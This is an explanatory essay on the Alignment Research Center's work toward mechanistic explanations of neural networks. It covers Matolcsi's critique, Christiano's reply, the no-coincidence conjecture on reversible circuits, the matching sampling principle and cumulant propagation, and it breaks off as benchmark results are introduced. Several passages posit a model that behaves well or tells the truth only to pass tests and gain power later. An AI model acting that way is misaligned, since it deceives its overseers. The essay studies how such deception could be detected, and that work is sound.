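The evidence for this view is mainly how the grids look. A grid in which a person sees no mechanism may still have structure that an algorithm could use. Wolfram wants an explanation that people can follow, while ARC would accept a formal text that no human could read.

Wolfram's later work also qualifies the conclusion. In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), he used the same kind of random changes to find cellular automata that met various goals, such as producing three equal blocks of colour after 50 steps. At first the patterns became more complicated, and a standard compression program compressed them less. As the automata approached the goal, the patterns became more compressible again, and patches of recognisable mechanism appeared. When solutions also had to survive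 small disturbances, the exact solutions were often simple.

Training for a simple purpose can remove much of the irreducibility it produces along the way. Wolfram was writing about biology, and his result depends on the goal being simple and on training continuing for long enough. Predicting text from the internet is not obviously a simple goal, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

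In July 2026, Wolfram returned to trained networks in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*. He argues that they are almost never an "understandable mechanism", and that irreducible behaviour can always "spurt out" unexpectedly. He illustrates this with Turing machines, very simple model computers. One correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. A smaller machine first fails at 7, which it turns into 9.

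However, surprising behaviour can have a short explanation. This smaller machine makes mistakes on exactly the numbers that end in 111 in binary, because it then writes extra digits on its way back across the tape.

### Averages of unpredictable outputs

Even if single outputs are irreducible, their average may be easy to find. Rule 30, for example, updates each cell by copying or flipping its left neighbour's value, depending on the cell itself and its right neighbour. Suppose we choose a long starting row by coin flips. The value of a given cell after t steps depends on 2t + 1 cells of that row.

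Flipping the leftmost of these cells always flips the result. This is true after one step because, under the rule, changing the left neighbour always changes the new value. At each later step, only the left neighbour can depend on the leftmost starting cell, so the change is passed on again. The possible starting rows therefore form pairs that differ only in the leftmost cell, and in each pair one row gives 0 and the other gives 1. The average result over all starting rows is exactly one half, even after a million steps, although we may have no quick way to work out the result for any particular row.

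Wolfram himself points out that physicists can work out the properties of a gas by averaging over the possible arrangements of its molecules, without following each one. He also gives an example in which a short argument settles a question about every input. One three-colour automaton appears to double the length of any block of cells, but only after a complicated, random-looking process. The white boundary at the edge of the pattern either stays where it is or moves left, so the pattern can never expand. The boundary could stop for good before the pattern settled only if everything inside died out, and the rule that operates inside makes this impossible. The automaton therefore always doubles the block, though the time it takes fluctuates irregularly.

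Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle if a mechanistic estimator only has to match sampling, because it then does not have to be faster than a single run of the network.

But these examples show only that some averages have a shortcut, not that all do, and rule 30 has a special symmetry that a trained network may lack. We also learn little about rare failures from a good estimate of the average, and Wolfram warns that there is no general limit to how rare a program's unexpected behaviour can be. Still, an unpredictable output would not be enough to refute ARC's position, which would require an improbable average, or an improbable frequency of failures, that nothing in the network explains.

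### "Barack" and "Obama"

Matolcsi's main objection to ARC's programme, by contrast, does not require any complicated computation. Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama", because a man of that name became president of the United States and the two words often appeared together in the training data. An explanation of the network cannot include the history that led to his election. Within the network, the pairing is an *empirical regularity*, a brute fact learned from the data.

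Once we accept some behaviour as brute fact, it is hard to decide which behaviour still needs an explanation. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. We could call this an empirical regularity too, but the model might behave well only because this helps it pass tests and gain power later. An explanation that left out this reason would be useless for ARC's purpose, which is to detect such deception.

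In 2025, ARC planned to have an algorithm build an explanation while the network trained, rather than draw a sharp line. The algorithm would use a fixed share of the training computation, and a scoring rule would reward it for explaining the things that matter most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a rule.

He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned that gravity causes both. By ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But if the scoring rule rewards such explanations, the algorithm may use its limited computation to rediscover Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's behaviour. There are countless other facts it could try to explain, and it might run out of computation before it reached any that are relevant to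 deception.

One solution would be to explain only as much as the model understands. Matolcsi worried that this makes little sense for many networks. For example, ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "understands".

Another participant pointed out that ordinary training already faces a similar problem. A language model has too few weights to store a separate fact about every kind of falling fruit, so training must find general rules in some cases and memorise facts in others. Perhaps the search for explanations could work the same way. Matolcsi replied that training only has to improve performance, while the explanation must also reveal deception when doing so doesn't improve performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't improve it either.

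The problem also extends beyond the model. If an AI system uses a Python interpreter to run code, an explanation of its success has to include that the interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation also depends on the web and on human behaviour. Using a second network to generate all the inputs from random numbers would make the input distribution fully known, but it would not remove the brute facts, because developers would have to train that network on real data and it would then contain them.

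A researcher at ARC agreed during the discussion that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, but thought these would be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and said people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

### Christiano's reply

In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had returned to ARC, replied in the same thread that ARC's plan had become more definite and more ambitious. In 2025 ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now agreed that this was dangerous, because one could then treat "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact too.

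ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation. Suppose a chess program plays against a known opponent, and losing its queen makes it 96.2 per cent less likely to win. The rules and the two programs completely determine this figure, so on this view ARC should be able to estimate it from the programs more accurately than by playing a number of games. ARC accepts brute facts only where inputs come from an unknown distribution, such as text written by people.

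ARC used to imagine a single estimator, G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X using an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators, Gₘ(X | π), where m is the amount of computation available. π can be empty if X comes from a random network, but for a trained network it describes the network's structure. A network with a trillion weights should have a single explanation, about as large as the network itself, that helps answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may require up to about n more bits of explanation.

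The explanation therefore does not have to anticipate which questions matter. It should cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator deals with the remaining unstructured detail by computing for longer. This approach accepts part of the pessimistic view, namely that much of the detail has no explanation of its own. But ARC claims that the detail does not prevent accurate estimates with a reasonable amount of computation.

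Christiano proposes looking for the simplest facts about the data from which the model's performance follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. It could be a fact about the data if someone had removed every example on which the model would behave badly, but no sensible learning method would assume that this had happened. The explanation should instead derive the model's good behaviour from simpler facts about the data and the computation in its weights.

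This answers the objection that accepting brute facts leaves no place to stop, at least for systems in which every part is a known program. We could no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by calling its behaviour an empirical regularity. This also removes the need to rank all the facts about a network's internal computation by importance.

The example of the apples and the Moon is harder to dismiss, because both facts come from the data. A preference for simple facts could still favour gravity, even if the model has not learned it. Christiano acknowledges that one must still choose which facts to include, and suggests training on a similar prediction task to include roughly those the model learned. This may work, but it leaves part of Matolcsi's question unanswered, namely how to match an explanation to what a model has learned.

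It may also be difficult to separate facts about the data from the model's own computation. For example, "assistants in the training text usually tell the truth" could be a simple and accurate fact about the data, but it would not show whether a model tells the truth for its own sake or only to pass tests. The explanation of the weights would have to show that. Christiano considers the line between data and computation conceptually clear but says that real work remains, which ARC has put off until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. He also accepts that nothing guarantees the safety of an AI system built by another AI system.

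The new plan still relies on the claim that an explanation roughly no longer than the network is enough, and Christiano's reply gives no worked example of a trained network where this holds. ARC's aim of learning the explanation during training also matters, because obfuscation could make a finished network's structure very hard to recover.

Matolcsi replied to Christiano's update that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it. In his original critique, he had written that he would change his mind to some extent if a single method explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and hopeful that the method could extend to networks trained on real data.

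## Whether a very unlikely property of a circuit always has a short, checkable reason

It is hard to settle whether some computations behave improbably for no reason without an exact definition of "reason", so in 2023 ARC turned the no-coincidence principle into a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3n bits. Each gate maps three bits to three bits and always gives different outputs for different inputs, so we can undo every gate, and the whole circuit permutes its 2³ⁿ possible inputs. An input is a *hit* if both it and its output end in n zeros. The unlikely property is that a circuit has no hits.

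ARC conjectures that there is an algorithm V, the *verifier*, that receives a circuit and an advice string, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit without hits, some advice string makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates each. The wires go to the gates at random, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

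To see how improbable it is to have no hits, treat the circuit as a random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the first 2n bits are free. Each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If we treat these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs and 1,024 expected hits, so the probability of no hits is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

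Some circuits still have no hits. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. The advice string can just be a note that the circuit flips the last n bits, which V can check by reading the gates.

We should not expect even one circuit of this kind to have no hits by pure luck. Hilton's argument compares the improbability of having no hits with the number of bits needed to specify a circuit. At n = 20, specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes about 186,000 bits, while having no hits amounts to 1.5 million bits of surprise.

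At n = 10 the comparison goes the other way. Specifying a circuit takes about 21,000 bits and the property carries only 1,500 bits of surprise, so many circuits should have the property by chance. This doesn't threaten the conjecture. Such coincidences become likely only when a circuit's description is longer than about 2ⁿ bits. V's time limit is some fixed power of the circuit's size, so for circuits this large V can have enough time to try all 2²ⁿ inputs.

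Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that have hits. In ARC's example, a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits don't affect whether there is a hit, so only 2ⁿ cases remain, each with a 2⁻ⁿ probability of being a hit. On average, one of these is a hit, and the probability of none is 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept every such circuit that has no hits. If it cannot distinguish these from the rest, it must also accept the 63 per cent that have hits. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny share of all random circuits.

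### Triangles and earlier versions

ARC first tried the principle on graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and any two points from different groups are joined with a probability of about 1/√n, so the expected number of triangles is about n^1.5. ARC considered a count above n^(1.75 + ε) outrageous, for any fixed ε > 0. If the count followed a normal distribution, then for large n we would not expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have such a high count by chance.

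In this setting V has to run in time proportional to the number of edges, because with more time it could count the triangles. The principle is true here. The advice can be a list of numbers, one for each point in two of the groups, with the squares in each group adding up to 1. V multiplies the numbers at the two ends of each edge between these groups, adds up the products, and compares the total with what evenly spread edges would give. In a random graph, almost certainly no list produces a discrepancy of more than about n^(1/4). By a standard inequality of linear algebra, a graph with an extremely unlikely number of triangles always has a list that produces a larger one.

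So the only kind of reason for a graph to have too many triangles is that its edges are unevenly spread. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer cycles and permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to make the principle interesting, and moved on to circuits.

*refuting NCP*, a sceptic's working notes, predicts that the principle holds for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but fails in general. One candidate counterexample in the notes is a random logic formula that almost certainly has no solution, although known methods usually need exponentially long proofs to show this. But such a formula is expected to have no solution, so there is no coincidence to explain.

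ARC's first version for circuits used ordinary ones that turn n bits into a single bit. The supposedly outrageous property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version failed for two reasons:

- Random circuits of this type do not behave like random functions. Once two inputs lead to the same values in one layer, all later layers treat them alike, so differences between inputs tend to disappear. Many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, and then a constant output of 1 is not surprising.
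- V needs no advice. It can run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if the output is always 1. A circuit that outputs 1 on half its inputs passes 20 such checks only about once in a million times.

The second version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the property was that the output is never all zeros. The sampling verifier does not work here, because if a circuit behaves like a random function, each run gives all zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 100, it would take about 10³⁰ runs to find an all-zero output. But deep random circuits of this type still tend to give the same output for every input.

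Reversible circuits solve this problem because two different inputs never produce the same output. ARC is not committed to the conjecture's exact wording and would revise it if someone found a clever verifier that made this version trivial too.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

A property is in the class *NP* if every object that has it has a short certificate proving this, which an efficient program can check. It is in *coNP* if every object that lacks it has such a certificate proving that it does. Having no hits is in coNP, because a single hit proves that a circuit lacks this property, but a certificate that a circuit has no hits would have to rule out 2²ⁿ inputs.

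ARC shows that deciding whether a circuit has this property is among the hardest problems in coNP. Any ordinary circuit D that turns n bits into one bit can be used to build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, the new circuit changes nothing. If D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. An input that ends in n zeros therefore keeps them exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has no hits exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's post accidentally has this the wrong way round.) Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is *NP-complete*, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

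Suppose V never made a mistake, so that no advice string could make it accept a circuit with hits. The advice would then be a certificate that a circuit has no hits. Every property in coNP would have such certificates, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit with hits, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits, it would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

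The conjecture is also hard to refute. It would be true if NP equalled coNP, so any refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

There may be another obstacle to a proof. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has no hits by pure luck. ARC still thinks that finding a particular verifier that probably works is realistic. As of December 2026, no published proof or refutation appears to exist, and no verifier is known that makes the conjecture trivially true.

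### Reducing the share of mistakes

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, examines whether a verifier that works for 99 per cent of circuits could be turned into a better one. It uses a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, in which the 99 per cent refers only to random circuits that have hits.

Call a circuit a *mistake* if it has hits but some advice string makes V accept it. The advice string and one of the hits together certify that the circuit is a mistake, so deciding whether a circuit is a mistake is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit has hits is NP-complete, so an efficient translation turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has hits exactly when C is a mistake. The improved verifier accepts C only if it receives advice that makes V accept both C and f(C).

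If C has no hits, it is not a mistake, so f(C) has no hits either, and suitable advice exists for both. If C is a mistake, f(C) has hits, and V accepts C only if f(C) is also a mistake.

The argument needs an extra assumption, which the post calls *Reduction-Regularity*. Roughly, the assumption is that one can choose the translation so that at least a fixed share δ of the translated mistakes are not mistakes. Each round then multiplies the share of mistakes by at most 1 − δ. For example, if δ = 0.1, 88 rounds are enough to reduce the share of mistakes from 1 per cent to below one in a million.

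However, if the time needed for each translation grows with the square of the circuit's size, every round doubles the exponent in the bound on V's running time. After 88 rounds, the exponent is about 3 × 10²⁶ times as large. The running time is still technically polynomial, but no computer could run such a verifier.

The assumption is also open to doubt because V is reliable on most *random* circuits with hits, but f(C) is not random. The translation might preserve whatever structure misled V about C. The post argues that translating through an intermediate problem would probably destroy such structure, and calls the assumption "quite reasonable". It nonetheless leans towards the conjecture being false.

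ARC researchers replied in the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. One found the improved version plausible but did not see why the assumption should hold. Another considered a V whose running time grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the share of mistakes. Because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, ε could be made too small to allow even a single mistake without making V too slow. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and this researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could show such an equivalence so easily.

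### How random a random reversible circuit is

The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation. Gowers conjectured that such circuits, if deep enough, are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, describe the conjecture as still wide open. A proof would imply that one-way functions exist.

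Researchers can prove a weaker property called approximate *k-wise independence*. For any k different inputs, the k outputs together must have almost the same distribution as k different strings drawn at random. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved this for circuits in which every gate acts on neighbouring wires in a fixed layout. For N wires in a line, a depth of about N × k², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough for an error of at most 2^(−Nk). For a square grid, a depth of about √N × k³ is enough for an error of at most 2^(−k√N).

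*More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) shows that if gates can act on any three wires, the number of gates needed for an error of ε is roughly N × k × log(1/ε).

Independence of pairs is already enough to show that circuits without hits are rare. The expected number of hits is 2ⁿ. If the outputs for any two inputs behave like those of a random permutation, the variance is at most 2ⁿ as well. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the number of hits is zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean:

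2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

For circuits with 3n wires in a line, the theorem with k = 2 gives an error of at most 2⁻⁶ⁿ, which hardly affects the calculation. At n = 20, fewer than about one in a million of these circuits have no hits. This matters because Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if circuits with no hits turned out to be common.

The bound of 2⁻ⁿ is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but the true share in ARC's model must be far larger than e^(−2ⁿ). At n = 20, circuits that flip every bit, and so have no hits, make up at least about 2^(−186,000) of all random circuits, while chance alone would leave only about 2^(−1,500,000) without hits. Nearly all circuits without hits should therefore lack them because of some structure. It is not known whether a short advice string can always describe that structure in a form V can check.

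In 2004, Shlomo Hoory and three colleagues conjectured that if many independent local steps together give a 4-wise independent permutation, the result is pseudorandom. A step is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. They hoped that proofs of k-wise independence could replace a proof of pseudorandomness. In *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (2025), Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro gave a counterexample to the conjecture, and to the same claim with any fixed k in place of 4. Their steps are specially designed, so the result does not show that circuits with uniformly random gates fail to be pseudorandom.

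Even a proof of Gowers's conjecture would not settle ARC's, because pseudorandomness limits efficient tests that use only inputs and outputs. V can also read every gate, and it receives advice that may have taken any amount of time to find.

### A version for neural networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture closer to the systems ARC wants to explain. It replaces the circuits with untrained neural networks that map n numbers to n numbers. The weights are random Gaussian numbers, each layer has n units, and the number of layers grows like log n. Dunbar and Aaronson chose tanh as the nonlinear function because it makes the outputs for different inputs nearly independent in very wide networks.

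The inputs are the 2ⁿ lists of n entries, each 1 or −1. A network has the property if no input gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As in ARC's version, every network with the property must have some advice that makes V accept it, but 99 per cent of random networks must have none.

As stated, however, the property is not rare. Each number in an output is negative with probability one half, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and we should expect one such output across the 2ⁿ inputs. If the outputs are close enough to independent, the probability of none is again about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V would then have to accept more than a third of random networks, while the conjecture allows it to accept only 1 per cent. This version would therefore be false because the property is too common, whether or not short explanations exist.

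One repair would be to require only that the first n/2 numbers of an output are never all negative. The expected number of exceptions is then 2^(n/2), and the probability that there are none is about e^(−2^(n/2)), which is as small as in ARC's version.

Even then, the case that the property is rare would be weaker for networks than for circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that the dependence between a reversible circuit's outputs is exponentially small, while they prove only polynomially small dependence for networks. Making it exponentially small in networks might require exponentially many units per layer. They say they are "agnostic" about whether their conjecture is true.

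### What an answer would mean for explaining networks

Dunbar and Aaronson would take a proof of ARC's conjecture as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpreting networks feasible. They would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

The second inference is too strong. The conjecture covers every circuit without hits, so a proposed verifier fails if even a very rare family of these circuits has no usable advice. Training might never produce such circuits. A refutation would be the first clear example supporting the pessimistic view, an outrageous coincidence with no short, checkable reason, but connecting that example to trained networks would take further evidence.

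ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it would first check whether the wording was at fault. If it wasn't, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different research direction. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. For example, if NP = coNP, a verifier would exist whether or not its advice described anything we would recognise as structure.

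A specific verifier that worked because its advice described the circuit's structure would be more valuable. It would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs, at least for this one property of circuits.

Such a verifier would still need to be given the advice. The conjecture is only that a suitable string exists, and finding it could take exponentially long. A 1,000-bit string has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, so trying them all is infeasible. ARC's plan for trained networks requires a practical way to find explanations, which the conjecture does not provide.

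The conjecture's polynomial limit also allows advice as long as the square of the circuit's size, which would be around 10²⁴ symbols for a network with a trillion weights. ARC believes advice not much longer than the circuit is probably enough, but this is a stronger claim than the conjecture.

Finally, V gives only a yes or a no. In the example of the circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged, V may accept even though 63 per cent of such circuits have hits. Someone who wants to know how often a network produces a catastrophic output needs a numerical estimate, so an explanation has to do more than make V accept.

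## Whether reasoning from the weights can match sampling

Sampling estimates how often any network fails, using a known amount of compute. In 2025 ARC conjectured that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well if given suitable advice. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

### The matching sampling principle

The principle is about a network, or any other computation with adjustable weights, that takes two inputs, a context c and a remainder x. For a given context, the quantity to estimate is the average output over all x. ARC conjectures that every architecture (the network's layout, without particular values for the weights) has an estimator G that works for all possible weights. For each choice of weights there is an advice string, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' own length, with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

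- its running time is at most a fixed multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x, averaged over the same contexts
- it is mechanistic

Sampling with 1/ε² runs already meets the conditions on time and error, without any advice. The principle is therefore a substantive claim only because it requires the method to be mechanistic.

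The advice cannot simply state the answer, because each context has its own average and there are too many to list. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could itself be a program for the network to run. Advice written before the program is known cannot be specific to it, so if ARC required accuracy on every context, G would have to analyse the worst possible program without help.

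ARC limits the length of the advice for two reasons. It hopes to learn the advice while the network trains, which is feasible only if the advice is about as large as the network. It also believes it would be an extraordinary coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its own description could encode.

G may rely on the advice without checking it, whereas the verifier for circuits had to reject false advice about nearly all random circuits. Suppose that each setting of 160,000 bits of weights gave an unrelated table of 2³⁰ coin flips. The average of one such table typically differs from one half by about 0.000015, but the most extreme of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ tables would have an average of about 0.507 or 0.493, some 470 standard deviations away. If someone searched through all the weights and picked that table, the search would be the only reason for its average. Advice could state the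 average but couldn't briefly prove it. ARC has considered a version in which G must check the advice. G's running time would then be multiplied by the length of the weights, here 160,000, and ARC doubts that this would be practical.

### What to explain and what to compute

ARC's case for the principle starts from the idea that a discrepancy too large for chance has a reason. Take a circuit that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half holds with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both halves. An estimator given advice that the halves share x₂ can correct the mistake without running the circuit.

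For ARC's circuit in which only ten of 100 input bits matter, the advice should include the fact that the other ninety are irrelevant, but not the average output of 0.49. That average is accidental, and the estimator can compute it by trying all 1,024 settings of the ten bits.

With less time, the estimator can try only some of the settings. Suppose it tries 512 and counts each untried one as 1/2. If the outputs are like coin flips, the typical error is about 0.011. Averaging the outputs for 512 random inputs gives a typical error of about 0.022, so the advice reduces the squared error to a quarter of that from sampling. The advantage is larger with either fewer or more than 512 runs.

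An advantage of this size is useful but modest, and ARC expects an even smaller one in other cases. It therefore conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for all weights will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

Sampling can exploit structure too. *Importance sampling*, for example, draws inputs that are especially likely to produce a rare event, then gives each a smaller weight in the average to compensate. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, says that the strongest forms of the principle would require mechanistic estimators to beat such methods as well. One can express this requirement in the same terms by treating the entire sampling procedure as the computation and its random bits as the input x.

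### A word without a definition

The principle is not yet a precise conjecture, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule for mechanistic estimates is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, as in its estimate for the Liouville function. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 random inputs, it forbids inferring from this that they are correlated in general.

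Hilton says ARC can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but not by a rule that others could apply. In one awkward case from ARC's own experiments, Wu and colleagues handle smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers) such as tanh by computing averages over a single Gaussian variable from the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede this is arguably not mechanistic.

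Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general. But for a particular kind of network, one can compare a method's error and running time with those of sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tested its approach on the problem of estimating how likely a random vector in n-dimensional space is to lie within 90 degrees of all k randomly chosen directions. If the conditions were independent, the probability would be 2⁻ᵏ. ARC's algorithm takes the directions one at a time. It keeps a low-degree polynomial that approximates the function indicating whether a vector is within 90 degrees of every direction so far, updates it for each new direction, and finally computes the polynomial's exact average. ARC reports that this competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers this problem and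 two others, counting the solutions of random logic formulas and computing permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

### From one layer to two

For neural networks, the simplest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Two hidden neurons have the weight vectors (3, 4) and (0, 1), so they compute

z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and z₂ = x₂.

The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights are 1 and −2, so the output is

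u = ReLU(z₁) − 2 ReLU(z₂).

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. So z₁ has variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5, while z₂ has standard deviation 1. If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π). The expected output is therefore

(5 − 2)/√(2π) ≈ 1.20.

This result is exact, and we found it without running the network on any input. The two neurons are correlated because both depend on x₂, but the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

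It does matter once there is another layer. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer computes ReLU(u). The average of ReLU(u) depends on how widely u varies as well as on its mean. The variances of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) are 8.52 and 0.34, and their covariance is 1.27. The variance of u is therefore

8.52 + 4 × 0.34 − 4 × 1.27 = 4.80.

Without the covariance we would get 9.88, about twice the true value.

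We can estimate the average of ReLU(u) by pretending that u is Gaussian with the right mean and variance. The estimate is still inaccurate, because large positive values of u are more common than large negative ones. The *third cumulant* of u measures this lopsidedness, and we can use it to correct the estimate.

| What the estimate uses | Average of ReLU(u) |
|---|---|
| Mean of u, and its variance without the covariance | 1.94 |
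| Mean and correct variance of u | 1.60 |
| Mean, correct variance and third cumulant of u | 1.49 |
| Exact value | 1.32 |

The estimates are poor because u is a sum of only two terms. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms with random weights. By the central limit theorem, the result is usually close to Gaussian, so the corrections are much smaller.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for networks with many layers, called *cumulant propagation*. ARC researchers had proposed the general idea in 2022. Cumulants of order 1 are the means of the neurons' values, and those of order 2 are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of order 3 and above involve three or more values at a time and are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K:

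1. Start with the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. At each multiplication by weights, compute the new cumulants as weighted sums of old cumulants of the same order. This step adds no error of its own. In the example, it gives z₁ and z₂ a covariance of 4.
3. At each activation function, replace the function by a series of polynomials and use the series to estimate the new cumulants. Drop cumulants of order above K and the smaller terms of the series.
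4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then return the estimated mean of the output.

The series in step 3 is a *Hermite expansion*. For a Gaussian z with mean 0 and variance 1, it begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The polynomials 1, z, z² − 1 and so on are the *Hermite polynomials*. For such a z, the product of any two different ones averages zero, so cutting the series off after any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. The algorithm uses a separate expansion for each neuron, based on its estimated mean and variance.

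To see what gets lost when we cut off the series, take two Gaussian numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of their ReLUs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

In a random network of width n, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. At that width, the ρ² term makes up only 2 per cent of the covariance, and its share shrinks as the network gets wider. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps only the first term.

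But the same formula also covers a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. Here ρ = 1, and the first term gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.341. The estimate is 27 per cent too low at any network width, and the error carries over to every later layer.

Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once therefore need separate treatment. For variances, the algorithm directly computes the average of ReLU(z)², which involves only one Gaussian variable. For higher-order cumulants, it similarly expands powers of the activation function.

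If K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number, the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons come in matching pairs. When K = 1, the algorithm otherwise tracks only means, and the extra number is the sum of all the variances. It is needed because the average of ReLU(z) depends on the variance of z.

When Wu and colleagues ran the method without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

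### What Wu and colleagues prove

For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the expected squared error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The running time grows like nᴷ⁺¹, because there are about nᴷ cumulants of order K and passing each one through a layer takes about n multiplications.

To reach a squared error of 1/nᴷ, sampling needs about nᴷ runs of about n² multiplications each, or nᴷ⁺² in total. Cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of n at exactly that error. A slightly smaller error requires increasing K to K + 1, which multiplies its running time by n and removes the advantage. Wu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, with a running time of at most a constant times n²/ε² for a squared error of about ε².

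A *factorised* version removes this problem. When K is at least 3, it stores the cumulants of order K in a compressed form with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers. It gives the same answers, but its running time grows only like nᴷ. When ε² is at most a constant times 1/n², the running time is at most a constant times n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

These theorems have several conditions:

- the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian
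- the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows
- the activation functions are polynomials
- ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n

The error is also an average over random choices of weights, so it can be larger for a particular network. The theorems do not cover the ReLU networks in the main experiments because ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs. The constants may depend heavily on the number of layers, and the theorems don't give the width a network needs before cumulant propagation outperforms sampling.

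### Results at width 256

To find out, Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They used five sets of random weights and obtained the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. The results below compare the best versions with sampling at width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations.

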